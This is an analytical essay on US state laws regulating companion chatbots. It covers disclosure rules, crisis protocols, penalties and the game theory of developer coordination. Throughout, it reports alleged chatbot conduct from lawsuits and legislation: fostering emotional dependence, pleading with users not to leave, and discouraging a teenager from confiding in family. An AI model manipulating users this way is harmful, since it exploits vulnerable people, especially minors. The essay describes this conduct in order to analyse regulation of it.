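# State Companion-Chatbot Laws as a Way to Coordinate Competing AI Developers

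## Companion chatbots and the state laws that govern them

A companion chatbot is a conversational AI system that can sustain a human-like relationship with a user over many sessions. Some products are built for this purpose, such as Character.AI, where users talk with invented characters who may play a friend, a partner or a figure from fiction. General assistants such as OpenAI's ChatGPT can take on the same role when a user returns every night to talk about personal troubles, and some state laws are broad enough to cover these assistants.

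Twelve American states have laws on how companion chatbots may behave, all passed in 2025 or 2026. The laws require companies to tell users that they are talking to a machine, to respond to signs of suicide risk and, in most of the states, to protect minors from sexual content and emotional manipulation. States have taken the lead partly because Congress has done little to regulate AI (Levy, 2026, *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids*, Associated Press).

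State legislatures define companion chatbots in different ways. *The Chatbot Moment* (2026), a survey by the Future of Privacy Forum, a Washington think tank, found that California's definition depends on whether a system can simulate a social relationship, while the definition in New York's first law is based on what the system does, such as retaining information about a user between sessions.

### How operators earn money

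These laws apply to operators, meaning any person or company that makes a companion chatbot available to users in a state, whether or not they built the underlying model. An operator can make money from monthly subscriptions, advertisements, in-app purchases or the personal information users reveal.

California's Senate Bill 1119, which the legislature named Adam's Law, restricts companion-chatbot operators' sources of revenue other than subscriptions. It forbids operators to use a child's personal information to target advertising in a chat, or to sell personal information gathered from a child through the chatbot. Operators must also take reasonable measures to stop the chatbot from soliciting gifts or purchases as a condition of continuing the relationship. The bill shows which practices legislators thought were profitable, but its full text, in GovBuddy's *SB 1119* (2026), contains no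 revenue figures, and a ban does not prove that a practice is common.

Advertising income tends to grow with the time users spend in conversation, and so does the amount of personal information the operator collects. A subscriber who pays a flat fee brings in no more by talking longer, but the operator needs that subscriber to renew, and attachment to a particular character is a good reason to renew. Under either model, the operator has reason to make the chatbot hard to leave. Adam's Law directly restricts some of the ways to do this. By default, a child gets no push notifications and at most one hour per session and two hours per day, and only a parent can change those settings.

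### The deaths and the lawsuits

Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old from Florida, died by suicide in February 2024 after months of conversation with a Character.AI character. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued the product's developer, Character Technologies, that October. Her complaint alleged that the product had made her son emotionally dependent on it and lacked adequate safeguards for children.

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old Californian, died by suicide in April 2025. His parents sued OpenAI in August, alleging that ChatGPT, which he had first used for schoolwork, had become his confidant and had discouraged him from turning to his family. The case extended concern about companion chatbots to general-purpose ones, because nobody had marketed ChatGPT to him as a companion. Hoodline (2026) reported that his mother, Maria Raine, later campaigned for New York's second chatbot law. California's Adam's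 Law uses his first name.

*How Google is drafting AI chatbot laws around the country* (McQue, 2026) reports that Juliana, the daughter of Cynthia Montoya of Thornton, Colorado, began using AI chatbots at 13 and died by suicide within a year. By early 2026, the Future of Privacy Forum had counted 13 lawsuits, most of them filed by parents whose children had died or attempted self-harm after using a chatbot. The plaintiffs' two recurring complaints are that human-like design creates emotional dependence and that safety features, such as age checks and parental controls, were unreliable or absent. State bills later included duties addressing both complaints.

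The chatbots' role in these deaths is still mostly a matter of allegation. In January 2026 Character.AI and Google settled several lawsuits over minors' use of their chatbots, according to the New York State Senate's *AI Chatbot Ban for Minors Passes Internet & Technology Committee*, so those cases ended without a finding on cause. In October 2026 eight states sued OpenAI under their consumer-protection laws, Levy reported, accusing the company of hurting children and deceiving adults. Legislators acted before courts had reached a verdict in any of these cases.

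### From Article 47 to Adam's Law

New York was the first state to act. Its legislature used a 2025 budget bill to add Article 47, on "AI companion models", to the state's General Business Law, and the article took effect on 5 November 2025, according to Mondaq's *State companion bot laws*. Operators must have a protocol for detecting and addressing suicidal expressions. They must also notify users, at the start of an interaction and at least every three hours while it continues, that they are not communicating with a human.

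California's Senate Bill 243 came next. It was introduced in the state Senate on 30 January 2025, according to LegiScan's *CA SB243* (2025), three months after Garcia sued and while Adam Raine was still alive, so his death could not have prompted the bill's introduction. His parents had filed their own suit by the time the Assembly passed the bill, 59 votes to 1, on 10 September. Governor Gavin Newsom signed it on 13 October, and it took effect on 1 January 2026. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Understanding the New Wave of Chatbot Legislation* noted that SB 243 was the first of these laws with protections written for minors. The law also lets injured users sue, and from 1 July 2027 operators must report each year to California's Office of Suicide Prevention.

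Early in 2026 the Future of Privacy Forum was tracking 98 chatbot bills in 34 states, 53 per cent of them sponsored by Democrats and 46 per cent by Republicans. By November its *2026 Chatbot Legislation Tracker* (2026) listed about 126 bills in 37 states. Washington, Oregon and Idaho enacted laws in the spring, Nebraska followed in April, and Colorado, Connecticut, Georgia, Hawaii, Iowa and Rhode Island had done so by the end of August. Hawaii's law is already in effect, and the other nine take effect in 2027.

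Newsom signed Adam's Law on 10 September 2026, after a final California Senate vote of 39 to 0. The law replaces SB 243's provisions on minors with a much longer set, including risk assessments before release and, for large operators, independent audits. The main new duties start on 1 July 2027, but the deletion of the old ones has no such delay, and California statutes ordinarily take effect on the 1 January after signing. On a plain reading, neither set of conduct rules for minors will be in force in the first half of 2027, though SB 243's crisis protocol and general disclosure duty will continue throughout.

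On 28 October 2026, Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's second law, Senate Bill 9051-B. It bars operators from providing minors with twelve categories of "unsafe AI companion features". These include output suggesting that the chatbot is human or has feelings, flattery, encouragement to keep conversations secret, and the use of personal details the user disclosed more than twelve hours earlier. The law takes effect on 1 January 2027, about nine weeks after the signing. *New York's governor signs youth AI chatbot safety bill* (LaCasse) calls this a short turnaround. Article 47 also remains in force.

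The figure of twelve states comes from *What 12 State ‘Companion Bot’ Laws Demand of AI Providers* (Tobey, Carr and Atleson, 2026), an analysis by three DLA Piper lawyers dated 1 September. The two laws signed since then are in California and New York, which were already on the list, so the twelve states now have at least fourteen companion-chatbot laws. A thirteenth state could soon join them. Michigan's bill had passed one chamber by mid-November, and Pennsylvania's House passed a bill in September, according to the Williamsport Sun-Gazette's *House passes kids’ chatbot safety bill but gets pushback on invasiveness* (2026).

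Some counts are higher. *2026 Chatbot Legislation Tracker* (Gluck and Fryc, 2026), an August edition of the Future of Privacy Forum's table, lists enacted laws in fifteen states. The extra three are Maine, New Hampshire and Utah, included because the table covers all chatbot laws, including those on mental-health chatbots.

### What the laws have in common

Tobey and colleagues found four duties that recur across the twelve states. All twelve require operators to disclose, clearly and conspicuously, that the user is communicating with AI. All twelve also require a crisis protocol, meaning a procedure for detecting signs of suicide or self-harm and directing the user to help. Ten add duties towards minors, typically "reasonable measures" against sexually explicit content, emotional manipulation and design that maximises engagement, along with parental controls. Several prohibit operators from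 letting a chatbot pass as a licensed mental-health professional.

New York and Rhode Island were the two states without special duties toward minors. New York's October law adds such duties, leaving Rhode Island as the only one without them.

The state laws resemble each other more in outline than in wording. Washington, for example, requires operators to keep a chatbot from claiming to be human to any user, while several other states require this only for minors. Connecticut forbids offering a companion chatbot to minors if the operator could reasonably foresee that it is capable of certain harmful interactions.

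The laws have also quickly grown more intrusive. The 2025 statutes dealt mainly with disclosure and crisis referrals. The Future of Privacy Forum surveyed the bills of early 2026 and found that none would set session limits or automatically cut off a risky conversation. Six months later, Adam's Law set a default limit on sessions.

### Who must comply and who can sue

The definition of an operator determines which company in the supply chain has the legal duties. SB 243 defines an operator as anyone who offers a companion chatbot platform to people in California, and Adam's Law uses nearly the same definition. A small app company that rents its language model from a large developer is therefore an operator. The developer becomes one when it offers a chatbot to the public itself, as OpenAI does. Adam's Law excludes universities and employers that provide chatbots only for study or work, and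 it applies most of its duties only to operators that admit children. New York's 2026 law extends the definition to affiliates, subsidiaries and beneficial owners.

The laws differ more in enforcement than in the duties they impose. Some rely on the state attorney general, while others add a private right of action, which lets injured people sue.

| Law | Main duties in force | Enforcer | Private right of action | Penalty or damages |
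|---|---|---|---|---|
| New York, Article 47 | 5 November 2025 | Attorney general | No | Up to $15,000 per day |
| California, SB 243 | 1 January 2026 | Injured people, through civil suits | Yes, for anyone with an injury in fact | Actual damages or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater |
| California, SB 1119 (Adam's Law) | 1 July 2027 | Attorney general and certain other public prosecutors | Yes, for a child who suffers actual harm, or a parent on the child's behalf | Up to $5,000 per affected child for a negligent violation and $15,000 for an intentional one; actual damages in private suits |
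| New York, S9051-B | 1 January 2027 | Attorney general | No | Up to $25,000 per violation, plus damages and surrender of profits |

How a penalty is counted matters as much as its amount. Article 47's maximum daily penalty adds up to about $5.5 million over a full year, however many people use the product. Under Adam's Law, the maximum rises with the number of children affected. An operator could owe up to $50 million for a negligent violation that affects 10,000 children, and up to $150 million for an intentional one. A large company could treat the Article 47 penalty as a running expense, but would find that much harder to do with penalties under Adam's Law.

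New York's new figure is harder to convert because the bill text, the New York State Senate's *S. 9051--B* (2026), sets a maximum of $25,000 per violation without defining what counts as one violation. The unlawful act is providing an unsafe feature to a user, so a court might count by user, feature, or conversation. The attorney general can also seek non-monetary remedies, including the destruction of unlawfully obtained data and of algorithms trained on it. The B version contains no private right of action, although press reports in June said users could bring their own claims under the bill.

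California's two private rights of action differ as well. SB 243, whose text appears in AGORA's *California SB-243 (Companion chatbots)*, requires a plaintiff to show an injury but then allows recovery of $1,000 per violation without proof that the loss was that large. Adam's Law offers only actual damages, and only for a financial loss above $1,000 per child or emotional harm that amounts to serious emotional distress. Families can sue over its crisis protocol, default settings and list of banned chatbot conduct, but only public prosecutors can enforce its separate section on targeted advertising and data sales. Adam's Law was still the exception in its legislative session, since the other AI and privacy bills reviewed in the law firm WilmerHale's *California Finalizes Next Wave of State AI and Privacy Regulation* (2026) left enforcement to public authorities.

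Washington's companion-chatbot law includes a private right of action, according to IAPP's *A view from DC*. Oregon's law also includes one, with damages fixed by statute, according to JD Supra's *Proposed State AI Law Update* (2026).

### Why such a law might coordinate rivals

A coordination device is a rule or signal that lets rivals expect the same conduct from one another, so that no firm has to bear the disadvantages of restraint alone.

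Suppose two companion apps compete for the same teenagers, and the characters in both act hurt when a user says goodbye. This keeps people talking, but it also invites lawsuits and bad press, and the managers of both companies might be glad to get rid of it. Yet the company that removes it first may have shorter sessions and lose some users to the other app, so both keep it, even if neither is especially callous.

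A behavioural law, one that regulates what a chatbot does rather than how its makers built it, could break the deadlock by setting the same minimum standard of conduct for every covered competitor. New York's 2026 law bars output framed as the chatbot's emotional appeals to minors. Adam's Law requires reasonable measures to prevent a chatbot from discouraging a child from taking breaks. Each company can see the same text and starting date and work out what a rival would risk by ignoring the law. A voluntary pledge gives much less assurance about rivals, since a company can quietly drop it when its numbers fall.

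The argument depends on conditions that a statute cannot guarantee. The feature must win users, or giving it up is no sacrifice and there is nothing to coordinate. The law must cover the rivals who would otherwise pick up the departing users, and someone must be able to detect when one of them cheats. The companies may also have been content with the pleading characters. In that case the law would still restrain them, but as an ordinary prohibition that they have every reason to evade, rather than as a way to drop a feature they wanted to drop but kept because of competition.

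## How a common legal minimum changes competition between developers

Each of the two rival developers can restrain its app by removing the pleas to stay when users say goodbye, or keep the pleas and exploit users' attachment. The table illustrates their dilemma with hypothetical profits in arbitrary units, listing developer A's profit first in each pair.

| | B restrains | B exploits |
|---|---|---|
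| **A restrains** | 10, 10 | 5, 13 |
| **A exploits** | 13, 5 | 7, 7 |

If B restrains, A earns 10 by restraining and 13 by exploiting, because some of B's users move to A's product, which is harder to leave. If B exploits, A earns 5 by restraining and 7 by exploiting. Whatever B does, A earns more by exploiting, so exploiting is A's dominant strategy. B faces the same payoffs, so both exploit and earn 7, although both would have earned 10 by restraining. This is the prisoner's dilemma. They earn 7 instead of 10 because the pleading no longer wins users from the rival but still leads to lawsuits and bad press.

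*The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, 2019) described the same trap for AI companies in general. The three researchers, then at OpenAI, worried that a company could move faster by cutting its safety work, and that its rivals would cut theirs to keep up. They listed five factors that favour cooperation. Four concern the payoffs: companies gain more from mutual restraint, lose less by restraining alone, and gain less by exploiting, whether alone or alongside a rival. The fifth is trust, meaning the probability each company assigns to the other's restraint. Trust alone cannot solve the dilemma in the table, since a developer certain that its rival will restrain still earns 13 by exploiting and only 10 by restraining. The researchers argued that regulation works by removing the option to underinvest in safety or by making it more expensive.

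They assume some advantage in being first to develop a system. Companion chatbots fit that assumption only loosely, because developers are competing for users' time, and that competition has no end point. But attachment to a character makes it harder to switch, so a user lost to a rival whose chatbot pleads with people to stay may not come back.

The table also leaves out the effects on users. If "restrain" meant keeping prices high and "exploit" meant cutting them, the same numbers would fit a price war, which Askell and colleagues note is mostly good for consumers. The case for helping chatbot developers out of their dilemma therefore depends on the harm that exploitation does to users, not on the developers' lost profits.

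### How large a penalty must be

A law can attach an expected penalty, *t*, to exploiting. Against a restrained rival, a developer then earns 13 − *t* by exploiting and 10 by showing restraint, so exploiting is more profitable only if *t* is below 3. Against an exploiting rival, it earns 7 − *t* by exploiting and 5 by showing restraint, so exploiting is more profitable only if *t* is below 2.

| Expected penalty | If the rival restrains | If the rival exploits | Outcome | Profits |
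|---|---|---|---|---|
| *t* = 1 | Exploit (12 against 10) | Exploit (6 against 5) | Both exploit | 6, 6 |
| *t* = 2.5 | Exploit (10.5 against 10) | Restrain (5 against 4.5) | One exploits | 10.5, 5 |
| *t* = 4 | Restrain (10 against 9) | Restrain (5 against 3) | Both restrain | 10, 10 |

If the penalty is below 2, developers continue the conduct and pay the penalty. If it is above 3, restraint becomes the dominant strategy and nobody pays. Each developer then earns 3 more than it did without the law, which gives developers in this position good reason to want it.

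When the penalty *t* is between 2 and 3, each developer wants to do the opposite of its rival, so in a stable outcome exactly one of them exploits its users. A moderate penalty can leave the developer that obeys the law worse off than no penalty would. At *t* = 2.5, for example, it earns 5, compared with 7 when there was no law. The penalty also protects only that developer's users, probably fewer than half of all users, since users move to the exploiter.

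Incomplete coverage causes a similar problem. If *t* is 4 but the law covers only A, B exploits and earns 13 while A restrains and earns 5, the same amount A would have earned by restraining voluntarily.

The size of the required penalty also depends on whether exploitation takes users from rivals or enlarges the whole market. Characters that plead with users to stay might make everyone talk longer, bringing every developer more advertising income. Suppose mutual exploitation earns each developer 12 instead of 7. Both developers then prefer it to mutual restraint, so they no longer face a dilemma that a law could resolve. Restraint becomes dominant only when the penalty *t* exceeds 7, because a developer facing an exploiting rival earns 12 − *t* by exploiting and 5 by showing restraint.

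Real companies compete month after month, and Askell and colleagues acknowledge that a single-round model makes cooperation look harder than it is. Suppose A restrains until B first exploits, then exploits forever. B earns 10 every month if it restrains, or 13 once and 7 every month afterwards if it exploits. Restraint is the better choice if B values next month's profit at more than half of this month's. Two patient developers could therefore hold back without any law, provided each quickly notices when the other cheats. Quick detection is easier to imagine with two companies than with dozens, and easier for a visible feature than for behaviour that emerges over weeks of private conversation.

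### When shared expectations are enough

The prisoner's dilemma may overstate what a developer earns by exploiting users while its rival shows restraint. If users resent a pleading character once a calmer one is available, that developer might earn 9 instead of 13. With no penalty, a developer whose rival shows restraint then does better to show restraint too, earning 10 rather than 9. If its rival exploits users, it still does better to exploit them, earning 7 rather than 5. The game has two equilibria, one in which both developers show restraint and one in which both exploit users. In either, neither developer can do better by changing course alone. Game theorists call this a stag hunt, after Rousseau's example of hunters who can catch a stag only by working together.

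A developer's best choice now depends heavily on how much it trusts its rival to restrain. If *p* is the probability that the rival restrains, a developer earns an average of 10*p* + 5(1 − *p*) by restraining and 9*p* + 7(1 − *p*) by exploiting, so restraint is better when *p* exceeds two-thirds. Two developers that both prefer mutual restraint can still end up exploiting because neither is confident enough that the other will restrain.

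In *A Focal Point Theory of Expressive Law*, the legal scholar McAdams (2000) argued that a law can supply this confidence even without a penalty. He drew on the economist Thomas Schelling's idea of a focal point, a solution so conspicuous that each person expects the others to choose it. When Schelling asked people where and when they would meet a stranger in New York if they had arranged neither, more than half chose Grand Central Station and almost all chose noon. McAdams claimed that a legal rule can also serve as a focal point, since it is public and usually the only rule of its kind. For example, people would follow an unenforced instruction to drive on the right because each driver would expect the others to follow it.

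The experiments McAdams reviewed lend this some support. In a two-player game with three possible meeting points, a recommendation from the experimenters raised successful coordination from 40 to 98 per cent. But those players had nothing to lose by following the advice. In the stag hunt, a developer earns 5 if it shows restraint and its rival doesn't, when it could have earned 7. McAdams accepts that when people stand to lose from failed coordination, an announcement may not reassure them and sanctions may be necessary.

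A small penalty can have a large effect here. A penalty of *t* lowers the confidence a developer needs from two-thirds to (2 − *t*)/3, so a penalty of 1 lowers it to one-third. The same penalty would not have changed any developer's behaviour in the original dilemma.

*Testing the Focal Point Theory of Legal Compliance* (McAdams and Nadler, 2003) reports a later experiment using a game of chicken, in which each player wants to be aggressive only if the other gives way. Messages that highlighted one equilibrium tended to produce it, even when the message was openly chosen at random. The chatbot game is also a game of chicken in the middle range of penalties, between 2 and 3. But a chatbot law requires both developers to restrain themselves, which is not an equilibrium in that range. The experiment therefore gives little reason to expect that the law's message would make up for the weak penalty.

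The focal-point theory also depends on one clear message. McAdams suggests that when several governments endorse conflicting rules, people may coordinate on a rule from some other source. Differently worded laws in twelve states might therefore create less confidence than a single law from one state or Congress. The duties those laws share, such as disclosing that the chatbot is AI, could still stand out.

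Game theory cannot establish that a market is a stag hunt. In his review of McAdams's later book, *Richard McAdams' The Expressive Powers of Law*, Eric Posner complained that game-theoretic models of social norms "seemed to be able to explain too much". The same complaint applies to the chatbot example, where changing one illustrative payoff from 13 to 9 turns a problem that requires a substantial penalty into one that an announcement might solve. Only evidence about how much developers earn from exploitation can show which number is closer to the truth.

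### When enforcers make mistakes

Whether obeying the law is worthwhile for a company depends partly on how likely it is to pay a fine if it violates the law, and how likely it is to pay one even if it complies. A legislature can set the size of the fine, but it cannot set the first probability or guarantee that the second is zero.

Let *F* be the penalty per child and *g* the extra profit per child from breaking the rule. Let *q*₁ be the chance that a violator pays the penalty, and *q*₀ the chance that a complier pays it by mistake. Relative to a world with no penalties, a violator expects to gain *g* − *q*₁*F*, while a complier expects to lose *q*₀*F*. Compliance is the better choice when −*q*₀*F* is greater than *g* − *q*₁*F*, which rearranges to:

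**(*q*₁ − *q*₀)*F* > *g***

The left-hand side is *t* from the earlier game, in dollars per child. The example below sets *F* at $5,000, the maximum for a negligent violation of Adam's Law. The probabilities and the $20 gain are illustrative.

| | Accurate enforcement | Inaccurate enforcement |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that a violator pays (*q*₁) | 2% | 2% |
| Chance that a complier pays (*q*₀) | 0.1% | 1.8% |
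| Violator's expected penalty per child | $100 | $100 |
| Complier's expected penalty per child | $5 | $90 |
| Difference | $95 | $10 |
| Gain from violating (*g*) | $20 | $20 |
| More profitable choice | Comply | Violate |

A violator's expected penalty is $100 in both cases. When enforcement is inaccurate, however, giving up the $20 gain reduces a developer's expected penalty by only $10, so it is not worth doing.

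Raising the fine enough to make compliance the better option might lead developers to exclude minors altogether. Under inaccurate enforcement, *F* would have to exceed $10,000, and a developer that obeyed every rule would then expect to lose more than $180 per child. Even at $5,000, violating is the less costly option but still costs $80 per child after counting the $20 gain. A developer that otherwise earns less than $80 from each child would do better to exclude children, assuming that this ended its exposure to the penalty.

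Penalties that depend on intent work better, if enforcers can establish intent. At the $15,000 maximum for intentional violations, and with the same inaccurate probabilities, a deliberate violator would expect to pay $300, and a complier who risks being wrongly found negligent would expect to pay $90. The $210 difference far exceeds the $20 gain. But proving intent may require internal documents that outside testers don't see.

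The wording of a duty affects both probabilities. Anyone can check whether a reminder appeared after three hours, but reasonable people may disagree about whether a sad reply was manipulative. A private right of action lets many more people catch violators, which raises *q*₁, but some of them may win damages or settlements from companies that complied, which raises *q*₀.

The gain from cheating also depends on what rivals do. In the original payoff table, the gain is 2 when the rival exploits and 3 when the rival shows restraint, because a cheater can take users from a restrained rival. Enforcement therefore has to be strongest when nearly all developers are complying, but that is also when an attorney general may be tempted to move on to another industry.

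### When the model's maker and the operator are different companies

When a companion app pays to use another company's language model, both companies affect how safe the product is. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2025) models such a supply chain. A general-purpose developer invests in safety first, and a specialist then adapts the system and can make it safer. The two share the revenue, which in the simplest version rises in proportion to safety, while each company's cost rises with the square of its own contribution. A regulator can set a minimum level of safety for either company or for both.

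In the paper's simplest example, every cost and revenue parameter is 1 and the companies split revenue equally. Without regulation, each contributes 0.25, so the product reaches a safety level of 0.5 and each company earns 0.1875. If the law requires only the specialist to reach 0.49, the general-purpose developer can stop investing, because the specialist has to make up the difference. The developer's profit rises to 0.245, the specialist's falls to about 0.005, and the product is slightly less safe than without the rule. Laufer and colleagues call this backfiring. They prove that, in this version of the model, there is always some weak minimum that backfires when imposed on the specialist alone, as long as both companies receive a share of the revenue.

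A stronger rule that covers both companies has the opposite effect. If the developer must reach 0.5 and the finished product must reach 1, safety doubles and each company earns 0.25. A verbal promise would not be enough, because once the developer had invested, the specialist would earn more by contributing less than it promised. The law works as a commitment device, and Laufer and colleagues suggest that this may explain why some companies ask for regulation.

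State chatbot laws place their duties on the operator, so a small app company that rents its model is in the specialist's position. This is the arrangement in which regulation can backfire. The model's maker could leave the work of preventing manipulation to its customers, although customers facing large penalties would also have a reason to demand a safer model.

Other assumptions fit chatbots poorly. In the simple model, revenue rises with safety, whereas companion apps face a dilemma because restraint loses them users. The fuller version fits better because it adds performance as a separate source of revenue. The model also concerns a supplier and its customer, so it does not show what happens when two apps compete for the same teenagers. Finally, its companies always meet the legal minimum, as if the law penalized every violator and never penalized a company that complied. This is optimistic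 for a duty as hard to judge as avoiding emotional manipulation.

Askell and colleagues acknowledge similar limits in their own game-theoretic model: restraint comes in degrees, rivals may misread each other's conduct, and a company may fall short without deciding to. The last limit matters for chatbots because one trained to please users could learn to cling to them without anyone at the company asking for it. A penalty would then have to give the company a reason to look for the behaviour as well as remove it.

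### Why developers cannot safely agree among themselves

If mutual restraint would earn both developers more, they could try to agree on it privately, but the agreement might violate Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main federal antitrust statute, which prohibits agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. A promise between rivals to drop a feature that attracts users is an agreement to stop competing on that feature, and good intentions may not make it lawful. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), the Supreme Court rejected an engineers' society's argument that its ban on competitive bidding was justified because price competition would lead to dangerous work.

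Experts disagree about how far that ruling reaches. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) asked a panel of antitrust experts whether AI companies need special protection to cooperate on safety. One contributor thought the ruling arguably bars courts from offsetting harm to competition with safety benefits. Others thought existing law could already accommodate genuine cooperation, perhaps with guidance from the agencies. Almost nobody wanted Congress to write an exemption, and one contributor pointed to a long history of industries setting anticompetitive standards in the name of safety. Another preferred regulation in advance, arguing that the major developers' own incentives do not protect the public.

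Uncertainty about antitrust law can by itself stop rivals from talking to each other. The Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission withdrew their general guidelines on collaboration between competitors in late 2024, and in February 2026 they asked for public comments on new guidance. According to Just Security's *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration*, employees of leading developers often name their in-house lawyers' antitrust concerns as a central reason for not collaborating more. The article was written by people who developed a legislative proposal on the subject and so have an interest in this explanation, but it acknowledges that competitive pressure and personal rivalries also play a part.

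On 18 September 2026, four consumers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google, alleging an illegal agreement to slow the improvement of their products. *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026) reports that the complaint relies almost entirely on public statements and does not allege that the companies' safety concerns are fake. The plaintiffs seek treble damages, or three times their loss. The case concerns the pace of AI development, but a subscriber could make a similar argument about a companion app that became less engaging after its maker reached an understanding with a rival.

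The plaintiffs also point out in their complaint that Congress had enacted no exemption and that no agency had compelled the companies' conduct. They say they do not object to the companies asking the government for regulation, according to the Associated Press' *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026). Antitrust law makes much the same distinction. In *Parker v. Brown* (1943), the Supreme Court held that the Sherman Act does not apply to restraints that a state itself imposes, and later decisions generally protect competitors who lobby together for legislation.

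A statute lets developers adopt the same restraints without making a deal, since each is complying with the law independently. This protection covers only what the statute requires. If two operators privately agreed to go further, say by abolishing romantic characters for adults as well as minors, they would again risk a claim under the Sherman Act. A company can go further alone, but it may then lose users to competitors that don't.

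The *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* (2026), a bipartisan bill introduced in Congress in July, would protect collaboration on six categories of AI security risk, including weapons, critical infrastructure and loss of control over AI systems. It would not help developers cooperate on companion chatbots, because none of the six categories concerns emotional manipulation or the design of these products. A summary from Senator Adam Schiff's office states that companies would remain liable for coordinating on anything outside the covered risks.

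Self-regulation also seems to work better when a government backs it. Askell and colleagues compare the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, through which the American nuclear industry inspects its own plants, with the chemical industry's Responsible Care programme. The nuclear body has the better reputation, perhaps because it has an agreement with a federal regulator that can monitor the scheme and impose meaningful sanctions.

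### Raising rivals' costs

A large company might also support regulation because it would hurt competitors. In 1983 the economists Steven Salop and David Scheffman argued that a company can profit from something that raises its own costs if it burdens competitors enough. The competitors then raise their prices or leave the market, and the company gains their customers.

A common legal minimum can favor large operators because they spread the fixed costs of compliance over more users. Suppose risk assessments and legal advice cost every operator $1 million a year. An operator with 10 million users would pay 10 cents per user, while one with 20,000 users would pay $50. The large operator might therefore welcome the rule even if it had never wanted to give up any harmful feature.

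Federal officials have expressed this suspicion about AI companies. *FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions* (Godoy, 2026) reported that in September 2026 Andrew Ferguson, the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, said "everyone should be deeply suspicious" of companies that seek antitrust exemptions while lobbying for new regulations. He described this as his personal opinion. The headline of Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* attributes a similar view to the administration. Both were reacting to proposals for a coordinated slowdown in AI development, so their remarks are not evidence about who benefits from state chatbot laws.

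Support from large companies doesn't show which theory is right, because both theories predict it. The details of a law are better evidence. A simple ban on chatbots pleading with users who say goodbye should cost a small operator little to implement, and in the original dilemma it raises the small operator's profit from 7 to 10. Paperwork requirements would burden small rivals more. The evidence from Adam's Law is mixed. The law requires independent audits only for large operators and sets its maximum penalties per affected child, both of which spare small companies, but its risk assessments could still be a heavy fixed cost for them.

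Even a ban on conduct can favour one business over another. If a state prohibits emotional appeals to minors, a general assistant used mainly for homework loses little, while an app built around devoted characters may lose much of its attraction. The assistant's maker could support the ban because it hurts the app, and the ban could still protect children. The main duties of Adam's Law begin in July 2027, and what happens to small operators after that would be better evidence than anyone's stated motives. If they stay in business with more restrained products, the coordination theory gains support. If they leave and their users move to the largest companies, the theory of raising rivals' costs becomes harder to dismiss, although some of those operators may have depended on the conduct the law was meant to stop.

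## Telling users they are talking to a machine

All twelve states require some form of notice that a chatbot is AI. The notice costs very little to display, so it burdens a small operator far less than a risk assessment does. Some laws also require reminders to take a break, and some regulate what the chatbot says by forbidding it to claim that it is human.

### Notices, reminders and false claims

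California's SB 243 requires a notice to adults only if a reasonable person would be misled into thinking the chatbot was human, and the Oregon Legislative Assembly's *Senate Bill 1546* (2026) uses nearly the same test. A company that markets its app as an AI companion can argue that nobody is misled and that it owes adults no notice.

The strength of that argument depends on how much of the setting a court considers. In 2025 Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen of the University of California, San Diego, had participants hold five-minute text conversations with another person and a language model at the same time. When GPT-4.5 was told to play a persona, participants picked it as the human 73 per cent of the time. Text alone can mislead people, but those who download a companion app usually know that it is a chatbot.

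The Washington State Legislature's *Engrossed Substitute House Bill 2225* (2026) drops the condition and requires that every user see a notice at the start of an interaction and at least every three hours while it continues. New York's Article 47 is similar, but the opening notice need not appear more than once a day, according to the New York State Senate's *Notifications* (2025).

For minors, Washington shortens the interval between reminders to one hour. SB 243 set it at three hours but also required the message to suggest a break, as the 2026 wording in Public.Law's *Business and Professions Code section 22602* shows. Oregon requires both the reminder and the break suggestion every three hours, although the first draft of its law, the Oregon Legislative Assembly's *SB 1546*, set the interval at one hour.

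| Law | When the AI notice is due | How often it repeats | Break reminder for minors | Claims to be human |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New York, Article 47 | At the start, for everyone | Every 3 hours | None | No rule |
| California, SB 243 (rules for minors end with 2026) | If a reasonable person would be misled; always for known minors | Every 3 hours for known minors | Every 3 hours | No rule |
| Washington, from 1 January 2027 | At the start, for everyone | Every 3 hours; hourly for minors | None | Operator must take reasonable measures to prevent them, for all users |
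| Oregon, from 1 January 2027 | If a reasonable person would think it human; always for minors | Every 3 hours for minors | Every 3 hours | Same duty, for minors |
| California, Adam's Law, from 1 July 2027 | For children | "Periodically" | Usage reminders, no set interval | Same duty, for children |

Oregon's rule on false claims expressly applies when a minor asks the chatbot directly. Adam's Law also covers claims that the chatbot is sentient, conscious or capable of emotion. New York's October law covers deception about sentience too, according to a summary by the law firm Fox Rothschild.

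None of these laws dictates the wording of the notice. An earlier New York bill, published by the New York State Senate, would have required a fixed statement, either spoken aloud or written in bold capitals of at least 16 points, that the companion is a computer program and "unable to feel human emotion". Washington's law leaves the nature, location and exact contents of the notice open, according to Mondaq's *Washington's new AI companion chatbot law*. A fixed script would have put the same interruption in every competitor's product. With open wording, one operator can comply with a full-screen message and another with a line of text that users soon stop noticing, though the second may have to defend its notice as "clear and conspicuous".

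### California's missing six months

The gap that Adam's Law creates in California's rules for minors also affects the reminders. Eichen and Leong (2026), in *Adam's Law*, an analysis for the law firm ZwillGen, also say the law takes effect on 1 January and most of its new duties on 1 July. For the 181 days in between, California will not require break reminders or repeated AI notices for minors. The reasonable-person notice will still apply to minors, but it does not have to be repeated at set intervals.

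The age-determination section has no delayed effective date in GovBuddy's copy of the act. Operators may therefore have to sort users by age starting in January but not have to give children a reminder until July.

It is unclear whether legislators intended this. According to an Assembly committee's analysis, the trade group TechNet had complained about overlap between the new bill and SB 243, and deleting the old rules removes that overlap. A second bill by the same senator would have kept the three-hour message, at least in the January text printed in GovBuddy's *SB 300* (2026), but it went to the inactive file on 30 August, a day before the final vote on Adam's Law.

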